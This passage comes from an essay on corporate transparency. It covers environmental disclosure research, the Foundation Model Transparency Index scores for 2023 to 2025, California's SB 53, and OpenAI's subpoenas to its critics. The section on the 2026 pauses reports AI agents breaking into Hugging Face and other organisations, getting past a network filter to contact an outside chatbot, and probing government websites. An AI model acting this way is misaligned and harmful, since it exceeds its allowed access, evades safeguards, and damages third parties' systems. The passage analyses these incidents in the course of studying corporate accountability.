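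Marquis and Toffel found that companies that did more environmental damage were less selective in what they disclosed. Companies whose environmental performance was one standard deviation worse scored a little under half a standard deviation lower on selective disclosure. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*, explain that campaigners and regulators already watch heavy polluters, so these companies are more likely to get caught. A watchdog that looks only at the worst polluters may therefore miss some of the most misleading reports.

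The number of environmental groups in a company's home country made no difference on its own. But the gap between dirty and clean companies was wider in countries with more of these groups, and in countries with stronger civil liberties. Campaigners apparently had the most influence on the companies they were most likely to examine.

The measure gives a company that publishes nothing a score of zero, the same as one that publishes everything, though the results were nearly the same when the researchers left out companies that published nothing. A steelmaker that publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions counts as very frank, because those gases do most of its damage. The finding about heavy polluters may partly reflect this, although the researchers compared companies within the same broad industries.

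The study also doesn't show that most companies were misleading the public. Companies listed on a foreign stock exchange scored −0.106 on average, and others scored −0.051. Both figures are negative, so the typical company published slightly more of its serious damage than one would expect from a count of its indicators. The paper's description of the second group as nearly twice as selective is confusing, because that group was somewhat less frank.

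### What three years of transparency scores show

Since 2023, a recurring public rating has scored AI companies out of 100 for how much they disclose about their most important foundation model (a large model that people can adapt to many tasks). For the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), researchers looked for public evidence on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports how much computing power it used.

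| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Lowest and highest | 12 and 54 | 33 and 85 | 14 and 95 |
| Where the information came from | Researchers' search | Companies' own reports | Reports from seven companies, researchers' search for six |
| Indicators | 100 | The same 100 | 100, of which nine were unchanged |

The averages are weak evidence that companies became more open after their first scores and then less open. As the table shows, the set of companies changed each year, the researchers gathered the information differently, and in 2025 they rewrote most of the questions.

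Following the six companies that appear in all three editions removes the first problem.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

These six lost 11 points on average in 2025. The average for the whole Index fell 17 points, partly because newcomers such as xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

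Scores rose in 2024 mostly because companies were asked for information. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked each company to submit a report covering every indicator. On average, companies gave new information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to their scores. Without it, the average would have been about 44 instead of 58. AI21 Labs and OpenAI were each scored on the same model as the year before. AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the process, and its score rose by 50 points. OpenAI's score for GPT-4 rose by one point.

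It is less clear that publishing a company's score in 2023 made it more open in 2024, because the eight companies with earlier scores beat the six newcomers to the Index by only about a point. In the second round of the face-analysis audits, by contrast, the companies named in the first round did much better than the newly tested ones. But the small gap in the Index doesn't prove that the first scores had no effect, since the newcomers could have read the 2023 questions and prepared for them.

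Companies gained some of the points by describing what they already did. Scores for disclosure about the people who prepare training data rose from 17 to 50 per cent, largely because more companies said they used no outside workers. Among the eleven companies that did not say so, the score was 36 per cent. Similarly, the company Writer provided useful information by disclosing that training its model had emitted 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, but this did not reduce the emissions.

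*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) made many questions harder. A company could once get a point for saying that its model generates text, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model for. Fifty-five indicators were new, and another 36 were rewritten, merged or split. Wan and colleagues conclude that earlier progress has deteriorated, but a company that disclosed as much as before could have scored lower. Comparing average scores on the nine unchanged indicators would be a fairer test, though a small one.

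Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs reported the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its 2024 model but not its 2025 one. Of the companies the researchers contacted, 14 of 19 submitted reports in 2024, compared with 7 of 23 in 2025. One company that declined said its staff were too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. A voluntary rating probably has the least influence on companies that feel free to ignore the request.

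The 2025 results also show what companies choose to publish. All thirteen published their terms of use and a log of changes to the model, and twelve published tests of what the model could do. Only four evaluated the model's risks before release and reported the results when they released it, and only three showed how well their safeguards worked. None adequately reported how much the model's training data overlapped with the tests, so a high score may only mean that the model had already seen the answers. As with the railway, counting disclosures gives the easy ones as much weight as the important ones.

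Business customers may matter more than the ranking. Some companies told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part because their customers wanted to know more about the products. In 2025 the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sold mainly to businesses. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. The polluters responded to bad ratings rather than good ones, which fits this explanation, but five companies are too few to test it.

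### When a company gives the reason

The security of model weights is the clearest case in which the researchers themselves credit the Index with an improvement. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues found no public evidence about it for eleven of the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments. In the 2025 Index, eight of thirteen companies described how they protect their weights from theft. Wan and colleagues attribute the improvement to new disclosures that companies made for the Index. The two studies cover different companies and ask different questions, so the figures don't measure the size of the effect. They also don't show that any company's weights became harder to steal.

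Better evidence would be a company saying it had changed its practice because of a rating, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies seldom explain such changes. They cite a study by Kogen of a 2018 ranking of technology companies on free expression and privacy. Kogen read internal documents from Ranking Digital Rights, the group that produced the ranking, and interviewed people at eleven companies and fourteen civil society groups. Kogen concluded that the ranking had clearly influenced companies.

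In May 2025, OpenAI dropped a plan to end its non-profit parent's control of the business. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Campaigners had opposed the plan, but the attorneys general could have challenged it in court, so OpenAI's statement doesn't show that the campaigners would have succeeded on their own.

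Such statements may be unreliable in any case. A company that wants to look responsive may credit its critics for a decision it had already made, while another may hide their influence because a reputation for giving in tends to attract more demands.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 may not have been a response to outside pressure. They came after a summer of bad publicity, but the companies had also found that their models were breaking into other people's computer systems.

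OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. On 18 August, OpenAI announced the two-week pause in one kind of training. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

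Senator Josh Hawley's investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack can't have caused the first pauses, because he opened it in September, after they happened. The inquiry into the AI companies by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is harder to rule out as a cause. Axios reported that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

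The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July were worried about the speed of the whole industry, but OpenAI and Anthropic paused only particular kinds of training and testing while they improved security. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, which suggests that it paused to fix its security rather than because it accepted the letter's argument.

OpenAI paused more of its work in late September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training had got past a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, the pause followed something OpenAI's agents had done.

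A company whose models break into other systems has to fix the problem even if nobody outside knows, because the next target might sue it or the models might damage its own network. The incidents and the need for security therefore best explain the pauses. Publicity may have lengthened the pauses or led the companies to announce them, but nobody can measure its effect because the attacks and the bad publicity happened at the same time.

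Reputation more plausibly explains the companies' pledge on embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside the company. Dario Amodei made the pledge for Anthropic on 12 September, and Sam Altman soon said that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators can tell the public and the government whether a company has repaired a faulty test environment, though they don't repair it themselves. OpenAI's quick response suggests that it did not want to look less open than its rival. Amodei may simply have believed his own argument, and both companies may also have hoped to influence future regulation.

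The pledge is still only a commitment. To judge whether practice has changed, an outsider would need to know who chooses the evaluators, which systems they can see, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. Evaluators with enough access could also help explain future pauses. If a company pauses after incidents that become public but carries on after similar ones that only its staff and the evaluators know about, it is probably pausing to protect its reputation.

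### What the law adds to publicity

Publicity can lead a company to write a safety framework, and the law can make that framework harder to ignore. California's SB 53 lets the state's attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its own framework or makes false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risks.

The penalty is small for these companies. In February 2026, OpenAI was earning $25 billion a year, or $1 million about every 21 minutes. A $1 million fine would barely change the decision even for the much smaller shoe company in the earlier model. Added to the other damage from exposure, it would lower the chance of exposure needed to make the company unlock the doors from about 23 to 22 per cent.

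An investigation could matter much more, because the attorney general can demand documents that campaigners never see. If an investigation raised the chance of exposure from 10 to 30 per cent, the shoe company would unlock the doors instead of just talking about it. In Indonesia, too, a $50 fine did little to make factories pay the minimum wage until campaigns added the risk of losing orders. A legal finding against an AI company would also convince customers more than a watchdog's accusation would, and the company would find it harder to dismiss as campaigning.

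The two kinds of pressure therefore depend on each other. A watchdog can't fine anyone, but it can give the attorney general dated copies of a framework, the date of a release and a test result that shows a violation. If SB 53 had been in force when xAI released a model that lied more often than the company's framework allowed, that evidence would have been a good start to a case.

The law can't strengthen a weak framework, because a company can revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. A court may also have to settle what an ambiguous rule means before deciding whether a company broke it.

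Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, a year after its law takes effect. Auditors who can read internal records could check things that outsiders cannot learn from a saved web page, such as whether the company ran a test before or after a release, and whether managers overruled the staff who ran it. Outsiders lacked these facts in the dispute over Google's Deep Think.

But an audit against the company's own rules has the same limit as the law. If the shoe company's code allows seventy-hour weeks, an auditor who finds them will report that the factory complies. Similarly, an AI company could pass an audit with a danger threshold so high that no model is likely to reach it. Someone else has to argue about whether the rules are good enough, and campaigners and independent researchers can do that in public.

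### When a company investigates its watchdogs

Companies can also put pressure on the people watching them. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to several non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode and The Midas Project. The subpoenas were part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who was trying to stop it from restructuring as a more conventional business.

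Nathan Calvin of Encode made his subpoena public in October 2025. He said that a sheriff's deputy had delivered it to his home and that it asked for his private messages about SB 53, which Encode had supported. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief backing Musk's side in the case. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk, who owns a competing AI company.

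That is a fair question to ask a group that takes part in a lawsuit, and a rival's money would be relevant to how people read its work. It is a weaker reason for demanding messages about a state bill, which was not at issue in the case. It also applies less to The Midas Project, which had campaigned over the restructuring but had not joined the case. Some people at OpenAI were uncomfortable too, and Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the company's approach.

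A subpoena may be routine work for a large company's lawyers, but a watchdog with a handful of staff has to find a lawyer and search years of messages. Former employees may also stop talking to the watchdog if they think OpenAI will read what they say. In the shoe company's model, this lowers the chance of exposure, so a company can use subpoenas to make its empty promises less risky without improving anything.

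A watchdog can prepare for this by naming its large donors before anyone asks, which would address much of OpenAI's stated concern. It can also keep confidential sources' names out of ordinary email and arrange legal help before it publishes. Responding would still cost money, and a group that can't afford it may write about a different company instead.
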